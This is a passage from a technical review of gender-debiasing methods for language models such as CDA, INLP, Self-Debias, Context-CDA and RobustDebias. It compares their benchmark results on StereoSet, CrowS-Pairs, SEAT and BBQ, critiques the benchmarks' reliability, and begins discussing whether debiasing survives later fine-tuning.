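| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 | 84.17 |
| + CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 | 83.08 |
| + dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.20 | 83.04 |
| + INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 | 80.63 |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 | 84.20 |
| + Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.49 | 84.09 |
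| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.16 | 91.01 |
| + CDA | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.34 | 90.36 |
| + dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.37 | 90.40 |
| + INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.53 | 91.62 |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.49 | 87.43 |
| + Self-Debias | – | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.91 | 89.07 |

CDA helped BERT slightly on two benchmarks and made it worse on SEAT. In GPT-2 it helped on none of the three.

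The other rankings depend on the benchmark too. Dropout was the worst method for BERT on SEAT and StereoSet but beat CDA on CrowS-Pairs. SentenceDebias improved GPT-2's StereoSet score by 6.6 points, far more than any other method, but it improved the CrowS-Pairs score by less than one point and worsened the SEAT score. INLP came closest to winning consistently, with the best score in five of the six bias comparisons. Meade and colleagues nevertheless considered Self-Debias the strongest method overall, because it was more reliable across gender, race and religion. INLP, for example, worsened BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3% to 68.0%.

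CDA and dropout had almost the same effect on GPT-2's SEAT scores, although dropout involves no gender swapping. The original GPT-2 showed no statistically significant association on any of the six tests. After either treatment, it showed significant associations on three, with nearly equal effect sizes for the two treatments. The most likely cause is further training on Wikipedia, which both treatments involve. Meade and colleagues don't report results for a model trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which would have settled the question.

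SEAT also provides a small test of transfer to new gendered words. Three of its six tests represent gender by first names, and three by words like "he" and "sister". INLP and SentenceDebias use words like these, not names, to find the directions they remove. Yet in BERT, the average effect size on the name tests fell from 0.91 to 0.14 with INLP and to 0.42 with SentenceDebias, while it rose to 1.01 with CDA. The two projection methods may have made BERT's vectors for "John" and "Amy" harder to tell apart by gender, as Dev and colleagues found with older word vectors. A lower SEAT score could reflect either that or a loss of stereotypes.

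### Three sentence pairs

CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender items, so BERT's improvement from 57.25% to 56.11% after CDA is a net change of three sentence pairs. SentenceDebias and Self-Debias each changed GPT-2's result by two pairs. INLP changed BERT's result by 16 pairs, the largest change in the column.

When Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned BERT with CDA five times, the CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 2.15 points, almost twice the improvement. Their average of 56.11% matches Meade and colleagues' figure exactly, but the two groups' StereoSet results differ. BERT improved by almost four points in Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiment and by 0.7 in Meade and colleagues'. GPT-2 improved slightly in Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiment but got worse by 1.4 points in Meade and colleagues'. Both groups trained on swapped Wikipedia text, so details such as the amount of text and the learning rate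 probably matter as much as the choice between several of these methods.

### What a score of 50% can hide

Random choice also gives the ideal stereotype score of 50%, so a method that damages a model can appear to reduce its bias. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet result but also more than doubled the model's perplexity.

The language modeling score can be used to estimate roughly how much of that result comes from damage to the model. Suppose SentenceDebias made GPT-2 guess on a fraction q of the items and didn't affect the rest. Its language modeling score would then be 91.01(1 − q) + 50q. The observed score of 87.43 implies that q is about 9%, and guessing on 9% of the items would lower the stereotype score only from 62.65% to about 61.5%. The actual score was 56.05%, so this kind of damage explains about one point of the 6.6-point drop. The estimate could be too low, because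 rejecting a nonsensical word is easier than choosing between two sensible ones, and damage may impair the harder task first.

Strong preferences in opposite directions also cancel in the stereotype score. For example, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *KLAAD*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on counterfactual sentences written by ChatGPT. The stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 65.5% to about 56%, the best result in their comparison for this model. But the average absolute difference in log probability between the two sentences of a pair rose from 4.0 to 6.6, which made the typical preference for one sentence over the other about 13 times as strong. Their own method, KLAAD, left the stereotype score at 64.5% and slightly reduced the average difference, to 3.8. Fine-tuning on counterfactual sentences therefore ranks above KLAAD by stereotype score but below it by the size of the preferences.

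The sentence pairs themselves have problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) cataloged pitfalls in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender, and concluded that such benchmarks often fail to make clear what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions. For example, in a StereoSet item about a physicist, the stereotypical continuation describes an older white man with glasses, and the anti-stereotypical one describes a young woman with perfect vision. They differ in gender, age and eyesight, and only one mentions race, so nobody can tell which difference a model responded to. Even the item about girls being "soft" or "determined" doesn't offer true opposites, and a model may prefer one word simply because it is more common.

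*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that StereoSet scores depend heavily on the exact words in the test items. The researchers replaced the key words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Before any debiasing, Llama 3 8B's gender score fell from 72.3% to 45.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 69.3% to 51.8%. Changing the test words can therefore move the score more than most of the debiasing methods do. WordNet's synonyms are often stilted or belong to another sense of the word, so the new items may be bad. But if they are reasonable, most of the bias that StereoSet found in these models was tied to particular words.

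### Losses that an average conceals

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the debiased models on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, and found little loss in performance. BERT's average score stayed within 1.5 points of the original 77.7, and GPT-2's rose slightly with three of the four methods they could test. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever the task requires.

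Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, object that such averages include many sentences that debiasing would hardly affect. They applied CDA and other methods to BERT while fine-tuning it on the GLUE tasks, then scored sentences with female, male and occupation words separately. With CDA, performance fell more on sentences with female words than it did overall in all nine tasks. On CoLA, which tests grammar judgments, the score fell by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 points on sentences with female words.

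Some of the test groups are very small. On SST-2, the movie review task that Hossain and colleagues used as their only check for damage, CDA lowered the score by 0.11 points overall and by 0.81 on sentences with female words, or about one sentence out of 872 and one or two out of 187. QQP, the duplicate question task, gives firmer evidence because it has 40,430 test items. There, CDA lowered the score by 0.21 points overall and by 0.69 on the 7,415 items with female words. If these are plain accuracies, the drop on items with female words was about seven times the drop on the remaining items, which was about 0.10 points.

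Gender swapping may not be the whole explanation. Dropout, which ignores gender, showed the same pattern in all nine tasks, though more weakly. Longer sentences are more likely to contain a listed word, and they may also be harder. The search for gendered words also looks unreliable. It found male words in 90% of the items in one large task and in all 71 items of the smallest, perhaps because it counted the "he" in "the". If it also counted the "her" in "other", many irrelevant sentences ended up in the female group, and the true loss on sentences about women could be larger than reported.

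### The same methods on larger models

*BiasEdit* reruns several of the five methods on newer models, which are still small by today's standards. Each cell below gives the StereoSet stereotype score for gender, with the language modeling score in parentheses.

| Method | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 (93.4) | 69.3 (94.6) | 70.2 (93.6) | 72.3 (95.8) |
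| CDA | 63.3 (93.2) | – | – | – |
| SentenceDebias | 68.0 (93.7) | 68.9 (91.9) | 68.4 (93.0) | 68.6 (95.6) |
| INLP | 63.2 (88.2) | 52.2 (82.1) | 69.2 (94.0) | 68.2 (94.4) |
| Self-Debias | 60.3 (89.9) | 65.7 (58.6) | 61.8 (54.3) | 65.5 (55.8) |
| BiasEdit | 49.4 (84.6) | 48.6 (89.8) | 46.2 (84.8) | 49.2 (82.4) |

Self-Debias, Meade and colleagues' overall favorite, had lowered GPT-2's language modeling score by two points. In the three larger models, it brought that score close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the stereotype score stayed above 60%. The models could barely distinguish meaningful words from nonsense but still preferred the stereotypical word to the anti-stereotypical one. The language modeling score may have fallen because the prompt about discrimination makes both meaningful words more probable, so the method suppresses both and leaves the nonsensical word alone.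 Another possible cause is that the method was poorly adapted to these models.

SentenceDebias greatly lowered the score of the smallest GPT-2 but raised that of the medium version. INLP worked well on Gemma, though it reduced the language modeling score by 12.5 points, and it barely worked on Mistral. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

BiasEdit trains small networks that calculate changes to a model's weights. It has by far the best stereotype scores, but its training items came from StereoSet, which gave it an advantage because the test used new words but familiar sentence forms. In Mistral, editing moved the gender score on the items with synonyms further from the ideal, from 48.2% to 58.2%.

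Training on StereoSet doesn't reliably help when the task changes. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical answers, then tested them on BBQ questions whose text doesn't determine the answer, covering nine kinds of bias. The share of answers counted as free of bias fell from 52.4% to 52.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 50.3% to 40.3% in Qwen3 8B. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, raised Llama's share to 58.6% but lowered Qwen3's to 45.9%. On FairMT-Bench, a set of longer conversations, both kinds of training improved both models. The BBQ score counts an anti-stereotypical guess as free of bias, so a model that chose between the two people at random would get about 50%, close to these models' starting scores.

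CDA's gains also varied by task. Kim and colleagues trained three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on gender-swapped Wikipedia text. All three improved on CrowS-Pairs, by 2.0 to 4.9 points. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "Unknown", accuracy rose from 4.0% to 6.5% in Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 18.5% to 8.7% in GPT-Neo and from 5.1% to 3.8% in Gemma 2. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. The models scored lower because they almost always named a person, but they chose stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers about equally often. Llama's bias score was −0.06 on a scale from −100 to 100 before debiasing, so CDA had almost no measured bias to remove. These scores also cover every kind of bias in the benchmarks, while CDA addressed only gender.

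### A test in which CDA held up

Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *UGID*, report a much better result for CDA on new prompts. Their method, UGID, gives a model pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. It penalizes differences between the two sentences in the model's attention patterns and internal vectors, and differences between the probabilities of "he" and "she". The training set has only ten pairs of occupations, plus six pairs such as king and queen that teach the model to keep legitimate differences. KLAAD, another method in the test, also aligns attention patterns, but between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

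The bias score is a ratio, where 1 is neutral. Ding and colleagues don't define it, but it appears to divide the probability of one pronoun by that of the other, so a score of 7 would mean that one pronoun is seven times as likely as the other. The table gives the average score on prompts like those in training, then on prompts that Ding and colleagues call out of distribution.

| Model | Original | CDA | KLAAD | UGID |
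|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.14 / 9.00 | 1.16 / 1.16 | 1.03 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.84 / 4.48 | 1.13 / 1.18 | 1.01 / 1.18 | 0.95 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.41 / 16.06 | 1.14 / 1.26 | 0.88 / 1.04 | 0.98 / 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.20 / 29.31 | 1.12 / 1.14 | 1.08 / 1.01 | 1.15 / 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.71 / 13.50 | 1.14 / 1.16 | 0.98 / 1.61 | 0.94 / 1.01 |

(UGID's 2.14 for Qwen2.5 7B must be a misprint or belong elsewhere, since the paper gives a maximum of 1.42 for the same prompts.)

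CDA came close to the best method in every model and performed almost as well on the new prompts, which is evidence against the general claim that CDA fails under distribution shift. The gap between CDA and the best methods may not mean much either. The same few values, such as 1.13, 1.21 and 1.29, recur among the maximum scores for different models and methods, which suggests that the underlying probabilities were coarsely rounded. If so, the difference between 1.06 and 1.16 could be little more than one or two rounding steps.

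Ding and colleagues don't describe the new prompts or say whether the occupations in them were new, so the size of the shift is unknown. They also don't say what text they used for CDA. After CDA, Llama's perplexity on the sentences about words like "king" and "queen" fell from 118 to 3.8, so the training text probably contained sentences very similar to the test sentences. Several scores are below 1, so the ratio doesn't always divide the larger probability by the smaller. A strong preference in the opposite direction would then score near zero and could cancel a score well above 1 in the average.

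The experiment also casts doubt on the need for elaborate methods, because training Llama to make "he" and "she" equally probable was enough to make them about equally probable on familiar prompts. When Ding and colleagues kept this penalty on pronoun probabilities but removed those on attention patterns and internal vectors, Llama's score was 1.03, slightly closer to neutral than the full method's 0.94. When they also removed the pronoun penalty, the score rose to 4.56.

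CDA did less well elsewhere in the same paper. Neutral mass, apparently the probability left for gender-neutral words, fell from 0.02 to 0.000013 in Llama after CDA, but only to 0.013 with UGID. CDA seems to have balanced the two pronouns while nearly eliminating alternatives like "they". On BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, the original Llama scored 0.372, CDA 0.419 and UGID 0.342. Ding and colleagues don't say whether a higher score is better. If the score measures bias, CDA made the model worse on this task, and if it measures accuracy, UGID did. They also name CrowS-Pairs as a benchmark but report no scores for it in their tables.

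## Why counterfactual training can fail on new data, and three methods built to prevent it

CDA balances the counts for every gendered word on its list, but its results have been mixed. Research on other language tasks suggests one reason is that a model can get worse at using the unedited parts of a sentence when people edit training examples in only a few ways.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied examples that annotators edited just enough to change the correct answer. Suppose one sentence describes a woman with her two children, who are eating pizza, and a second states that the two children are eating something. The first implies the second, but if an annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second, the two contradict each other. A model trained on many such pairs learns to check the verb, but it may miss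 a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

### Edits that cover only some of the clues

Joshi and He explain the problem with a simple mathematical model. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each clue in the text is a number:

x_i = y·m_i + noise

Here m_i is the strength of the clue, and the noise has a variance of 1. Robust clues keep this relationship in new data, while spurious clues may lose it. A linear model multiplies each clue by a weight and adds up the results. With unlimited training data, the weights that minimize the squared error are

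w_i = m_i / (1 + Σ_j m_j²)

The formula treats robust and spurious clues alike, so the model relies on both.

An edit moves a clue by −2y·m_i, to where it would typically be for the opposite answer, and the edited copy gets the answer −y. A clue that the annotator doesn't edit points to the right answer in the original and the wrong one in the copy, so its weight drops to zero. This is the goal for spurious clues, but it also happens to unedited robust clues.

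The table applies this to two robust clues and one spurious clue, each with strength 1. The last column gives the mean squared difference from the ideal model's predictions on test data where the spurious clue carries no information.

| Training data (invented example) | Robust clue A | Robust clue B | Spurious clue | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
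| Originals and copies with A and B edited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Originals and copies with only A edited | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

Editing only A stops the model from using the spurious clue, but the model also loses B and ends up worse than with no edits at all. Joshi and He show that this happens whenever the edited clues carry a small enough part of the robust information. (Their proof leaves out a term, so the threshold they give is too high, but the conclusion holds.)

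### Training on one kind of edit at a time

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. For natural language inference, each training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited copies. The baseline used a similar number of unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Edits in training | Test: word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
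|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by four points and helped with deletions, which are the same edit in reverse. It lowered accuracy on every other type of edit, by as much as 14 points for negation, though that is only about 11 of the 80 test items. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, probably because the category is broad and includes many of the other edits.

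Counterfactual training did less harm on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit in the test. Training on negation raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it on word replacements from 65.8% to 63.2%. When Joshi and He repeated the inference experiment with 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited, most of the harm disappeared too. A large amount of unedited text seems to keep a model from relying too heavily on the edited clues.

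Joshi and He also found that accuracy on a different inference dataset, MNLI, rose as they added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed at 1,400. But RoBERTa scored lower on MNLI when trained on the edited data (70.0%) than when trained on the same amount of ordinary data (73.8%). The older BERT did about equally well with both (60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data).

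The edits also strengthened a misleading link between negation and contradiction. In ordinary inference data, sentences with "not" or "no" are often contradictions, and in the edited data this was true even more often. Joshi and He tested the models on items that contain a negation but no contradiction. On artificial items, made by adding the phrase "and false is not true", models trained on edited data had 49.6% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the baseline. On natural sentences, they had 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the baseline.

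### Swapping pronouns but not names

These results don't transfer directly to gender debiasing, because gender swapping keeps the correct answer, which reverses the effect on the clues. The clue that changes now occurs equally often with both answers and loses its weight, while the clues that stay the same keep their weight or gain some. Joshi and He list Lu and colleagues' CDA among methods that change the answer, even though gender swapping doesn't.

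A hypothetical classifier reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse. It uses three clues (the person's duties, pronoun and first name), each with a strength of 1 and, before debiasing, a weight of 1/4. CDA then adds copies of the biographies with "he" and "she" swapped but the names and answers unchanged. The pronoun's weight falls to zero, and the weights of the duties and the name rise to 1/3. The next table shows how far the classifier's score moves when a typical female clue replaces a typical male one.

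| What changes in the biography (toy model) | Before CDA | After CDA |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun only | 0.50 | 0 |
| First name only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A test that swaps only pronouns would show no remaining bias, while one that swaps only names would show that bias grew by a third. For a real biography, which has both, bias fell by a third. That reduction is optimistic because the calculation assumes that names and pronouns vary independently within each occupation. If they always agreed, the name alone could have the same effect that the two clues once had together, and changing both would have as much effect as it did before counterfactual training.

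When Webster and colleagues applied CDA without swapping names in earlier work, ALBERT's bias score for names rose, which fits this pattern. But BERT's score fell slightly, so the toy model doesn't reliably predict the outcome.

It also treats every clue as separate, whereas a pretrained model has similar vectors for related words, so training on one word can affect others. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) reports such a case in image encoders that follow text prompts. Before training, the prompt "the girl" steered the encoder toward an Asian person 54.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers then trained the encoder to respond the same way to prompts with different genders. Although "the girl" was never a training target, its rate fell to 14%, which overshot the correction because it is well below chance.

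### Rewriters that guess the context

*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a problem that can arise even when the edits don't change the correct answer. Its example is a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about those they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about those they like.

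To make the classifier ignore the reviewer's opinion, an annotator rewrites each review as if the same person held the opposite view. A positive review has a 90% chance of coming from a satisfied, straightforward reviewer, in which case the rewritten review would be negative. If it came from a sarcastic reviewer, the rewritten review would be neutral. An annotator who always assumes the most likely explanation never turns a positive review into a neutral one, so the classifier could still treat neutral reviews differently from positive ones.

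This example only works if the training data has no neutral reviews. A neutral review can only come from a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product, so the annotator would rewrite it as a positive one and make the missing connection. But Mouli and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the gap remains with complete data. Let the text be a number

X = Z + 2U

where Z is the attribute to ignore, either −1 or 1, and U is an unknown context of −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If X is 1, then Z = −1 with U = 1 is twice as likely as Z = 1 with U = 0. An annotator who assumes the likelier case and changes Z to 1 produces X = 3. Going through all the values this way connects 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but never 1 with −1. A model can satisfy every training pair and still respond to Z. If the annotator also considers the less likely cases, the pairs connect all four values,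 and the model has to treat them alike.

Mouli and colleagues therefore recommend sampling from all the likely contexts instead of choosing the most probable one. They ran no experiments, so it's unclear how often this problem matters. The problem could affect a gender-swapping rewriter that treats every surgeon named Taylor as a man.

### Context-CDA: more natural training text

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, by Parihar, Parde and colleagues, tries to fix a mismatch between the swapped sentences and the text a model originally learned from. The researchers argue that simple swaps produce unnatural text, which damages the model's general language ability. Their method, Context-CDA, has five steps:

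1. Swap the gendered words in sentences from a collection of news commentary.
2. Ask a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to rephrase each swapped sentence with more context.
3. Sample several rephrasings of the result and group those that mean the same thing. Use the model that is to be debiased to measure how uncertain the meaning is.
4. Discard the 30% of sentences with the highest uncertainty.
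5. Fine-tune the model on the rest.

The measure in the third step is semantic entropy:

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/K) Σ_j ln p(C_j)

Here K is the number of groups and p(C_j) is the total probability of the rephrasings in group j. The entropy is zero if all the rephrasings mean the same thing and 0.69 if there are two equally likely meanings.

Parihar and colleagues tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared it with the original models and with ordinary CDA on the same news commentary. The table gives the gender results for the two models that have exact figures.

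| Model and method | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modeling score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| + CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| + Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| + CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| + Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over CDA is in language modeling. CDA lowered BERT's language modeling score by 11.5 points, and Context-CDA avoided nearly all of that loss. For GPT-2, it avoided about 70% of the loss. Its advantage in reducing bias is much smaller. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT improved by only four sentence pairs out of 262 compared with CDA. Parihar and colleagues write that their method beats CDA on all the bias measures of this kind, but GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score was slightly closer to 50% with CDA.

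Their comparison with other debiasing methods isn't reliable. The GPT-2 figures for SentenceDebias and Self-Debias match those of Meade and colleagues, but with the two names swapped. They also come from a different test setup, in which the original GPT-2 had a language modeling score of 91 instead of 77.

It's also hard to tell which part of Context-CDA helps. Llama's rewriting might improve the training text even without gender swapping, but the researchers don't test sentences that were rewritten and not swapped. They tried discarding 20%, 30% and 40% of the sentences but don't report results from keeping them all. They chose 30% using StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the same benchmarks they used for the main results.

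Rewriting by a large model doesn't always reduce bias more than swapping does. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, rewriting left a gender gap of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for simple pronoun swapping. Context-CDA also has a potential weakness of the kind that Mouli and colleagues describe. Llama could add stereotypical details about a female engineer or a male nurse, introducing new bias even though the pronouns are balanced. Parihar and colleagues didn't check for this.

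The paper reports bias on standard benchmarks but gives no separate scores for occupations or gendered words missing from the training text. It also doesn't measure the mismatch that motivates the method. A simple check would be to compute the original model's perplexity on the swapped sentences and on Llama's versions. If Llama's text were no easier to predict, the better language modeling score would need another explanation.

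### RobustDebias: training for the worst-off group

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, change the training objective instead of the text. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over all examples. A model can therefore reach a good average while doing badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss of the group with the worst result:

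θ* = argmin_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, g for a group and P_g for the examples in that group. The loss ℓ compares the prediction f(x; θ) with the correct answer y. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to one group and 10% to another (invented figures). Model A has losses of 1.0 and 3.0 on the two groups, and model B has losses of 1.3 and 1.5. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is 1.20, compared with 1.32 for B. Robust optimization selects B because its worst group loss is 1.5, compared with 3.0 for A.

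In Gandhi and colleagues' method, RobustDebias, the groups correspond roughly to kinds of bias, such as gender, race and religion, rather than to men and women. If sentences about religion have the highest loss, training concentrates on those. The objective doesn't require the model to predict words for women and words for men equally well, or to give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, so any such balance has to come from the training text.

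That text is HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences that combine descriptions of people, such as "middle-aged", with nouns such as "dads". The model learns to fill in the noun. Gandhi and colleagues train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses each sentence's vector and tries to reconstruct it. They use the compressed vectors to sort the sentences into six groups, and add a penalty to keep those vectors from all becoming alike. They also give more weight to errors on rarer kinds of bias.

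RobustDebias therefore doesn't need a list of male and female words, but it does need a label for the kind of bias in each sentence. HolisticBias provides these labels, and was itself built from 594 descriptive terms. The method then selects the six largest losses in each group. Gandhi and colleagues write that they average these losses, but also that they follow an earlier method that keeps only the worst group. The formula matches the second description.

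The experiments cover four masked language models. The main baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, and several other forms of robust optimization serve as further baselines. The table shows the gender results after training on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. On SEAT, which tests associations between sentence vectors, a score of zero means no association.

| Model | SEAT: ordinary training | SEAT: RobustDebias | CrowS-Pairs: ordinary training | CrowS-Pairs: RobustDebias |
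|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.25 | 57.65 | 52.25 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.49 | 60.32 | 53.12 |
| DistilBERT | 0.72 | 0.44 | 40.29 | 44.85 |
| ALBERT | 0.69 | 0.38 | 40.15 | 53.49 |

RobustDebias was closer to neutral than ordinary training in every case. But the tables don't include the models' scores before any fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from reducing existing bias and how much from avoiding new bias. There is no comparison with CDA either. The bias labels also seem to contribute little here. A version of the method without them scored 0.27 on SEAT for BERT and 0.45 for RoBERTa, and the RoBERTa score is slightly better than RobustDebias's.

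Gandhi and colleagues then added 529,581 sentences about body type, age and ability to the training text, which reduced the share about gender from 34% to 8%. A method that protects small groups should cope well with such a change, and for three of the models the SEAT gender score rose by only 0.05 or 0.06. For BERT, it more than doubled, from 0.25 to 0.58, though ordinary training was still worse, at 0.84.

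In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues trained the models on the three original kinds of bias first and on the additional three afterward. After the second stage, BERT's SEAT score had risen from 0.25 to 0.55 with RobustDebias and from 0.62 to 0.89 with ordinary training. RobustDebias kept nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training, but its score did not stay low. Gandhi and colleagues call the method stable under this treatment. The data are hard to trust, though, because two different training procedures appear to have given the same results, which is very unlikely. In a version with three smaller additional categories, all seven of BERT's language modeling scores match, to two decimal places, those from training on everything at once.

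All of these tests use standard benchmarks. HolisticBias has different sentence forms from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so the results involve some distribution shift. But Gandhi and colleagues don't check which gendered words or occupations appear in both the training and test sentences, and they don't hold any out of training.

### Open-DeBias: new kinds of bias, familiar gender questions

Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025) claim in *Open-DeBias* that their method reduces bias "under distribution shift", but the test material they hold out consists of whole categories of bias, such as nationality or physical appearance.

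The method adds five adapters to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Each adapter trains on 500 BBQ questions about one kind of bias, and another layer learns to combine them. When a question has no clear answer, training rewards "unknown" and penalizes unequal probabilities for the other options. Every set of adapters that Rani and colleagues tried includes one for gender, so the main results can't show how the method handles gender bias without training on it.

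The table gives accuracy on gender questions. "Unclear" means the text doesn't determine the answer. Where two figures appear, the first is for the original model.

| Model and training | Test | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, five adapters including gender | BBQ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeBERTa, one adapter for age | BBQ | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, English BBQ | Korean BBQ | 0.31 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.82 |
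| DeBERTa, BBQ | OpenBiasBench | 0.14 → 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, BBQ | OpenBiasBench | 0.02 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.00 |

The perfect scores on BBQ are weak evidence of success on new data, because BBQ generates many questions from each template and the 500 training questions about gender probably share most of their scenes with the test. The model trained only on age comes closest to a test without gender training, and it answered 29% of the unclear questions wrong. It also had fewer adapters and less training data, so the missing gender questions may not explain the whole difference.

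The Korean test does change the language, but Rani and colleagues describe it as a direct translation of BBQ, so its scenes would be the same as BBQ's.

OpenBiasBench is a more demanding test than BBQ. It has 473,602 questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote about image captions. One caption describes a male in a green shirt playing with a frisbee, and the question asks for the person's gender. DeBERTa answered every unclear gender question in BBQ correctly but got only 40% right on OpenBiasBench, even though its training included gender. RoBERTa got 97% of the unclear questions right and none of the clear ones, which suggests that it had learned to answer "unknown" even when the caption stated the person's gender.

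## Whether debiasing a pretrained model carries over to tasks trained later

Many users fine-tune a pretrained model for their own task, such as sorting applications or flagging abusive comments. If debiasing survived fine-tuning, one group could debias a model once and everyone else would benefit. To test this, researchers debias a pretrained model, give it a new output layer and fine-tune it on a task without further debiasing. The task data usually has its own gender associations, so any disparity in the resulting classifier could come from the pretrained model, the task data or both.

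### Recognizing surgeons from their biographies

The usual task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography in Bias in Bios, a collection of over 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography uses either "he" or "she". Many researchers delete the pronouns first, but words like "mother" can still reveal the person's gender.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognizes as belonging to it:

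TPR(surgeon, women) = P(prediction is "surgeon" | the person is a surgeon and a woman)

The gap is this rate for women minus the same rate for men. Suppose the test set has 200 male and 50 female surgeons, and the classifier recognizes 160 of the men and 30 of the women. The rates are 80% and 60%, so the gap is −20 percentage points. Some researchers instead divide the women's rate by the men's, which gives 0.75 here. If an employer used this classifier to decide who sees an advertisement for surgeons, 40% of the women would miss it, compared with 20% of the men.

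To summarize many occupations, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, use the root mean square:

overall gap = √( (1/M) Σ_j (TPR_j,women − TPR_j,men)² )

Here j runs over the M occupations. If the gap is −20 for surgeons and +10 for nurses, the plain average is −5 and the root mean square is 15.8.

The overall gap can shrink without the classifier improving for either gender. When Zhu and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to this task, the gap fell from 15.7 to 12.1 points, but the share of people the classifier recognized also fell, from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men. CDA reduced the overall gap to 14.2 points with almost no change in either rate, yet the gap widened in 39% of the occupations.

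### Evidence that some debiasing survives

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) split Bias in Bios in half. They debiased RoBERTa while training it on one half, discarded the output layer, and trained the model normally on the other half.

Their method for gender was adversarial debiasing. While the model learns to predict occupations, a second classifier tries to predict gender from the model's internal vectors, and the model learns to make it fail:

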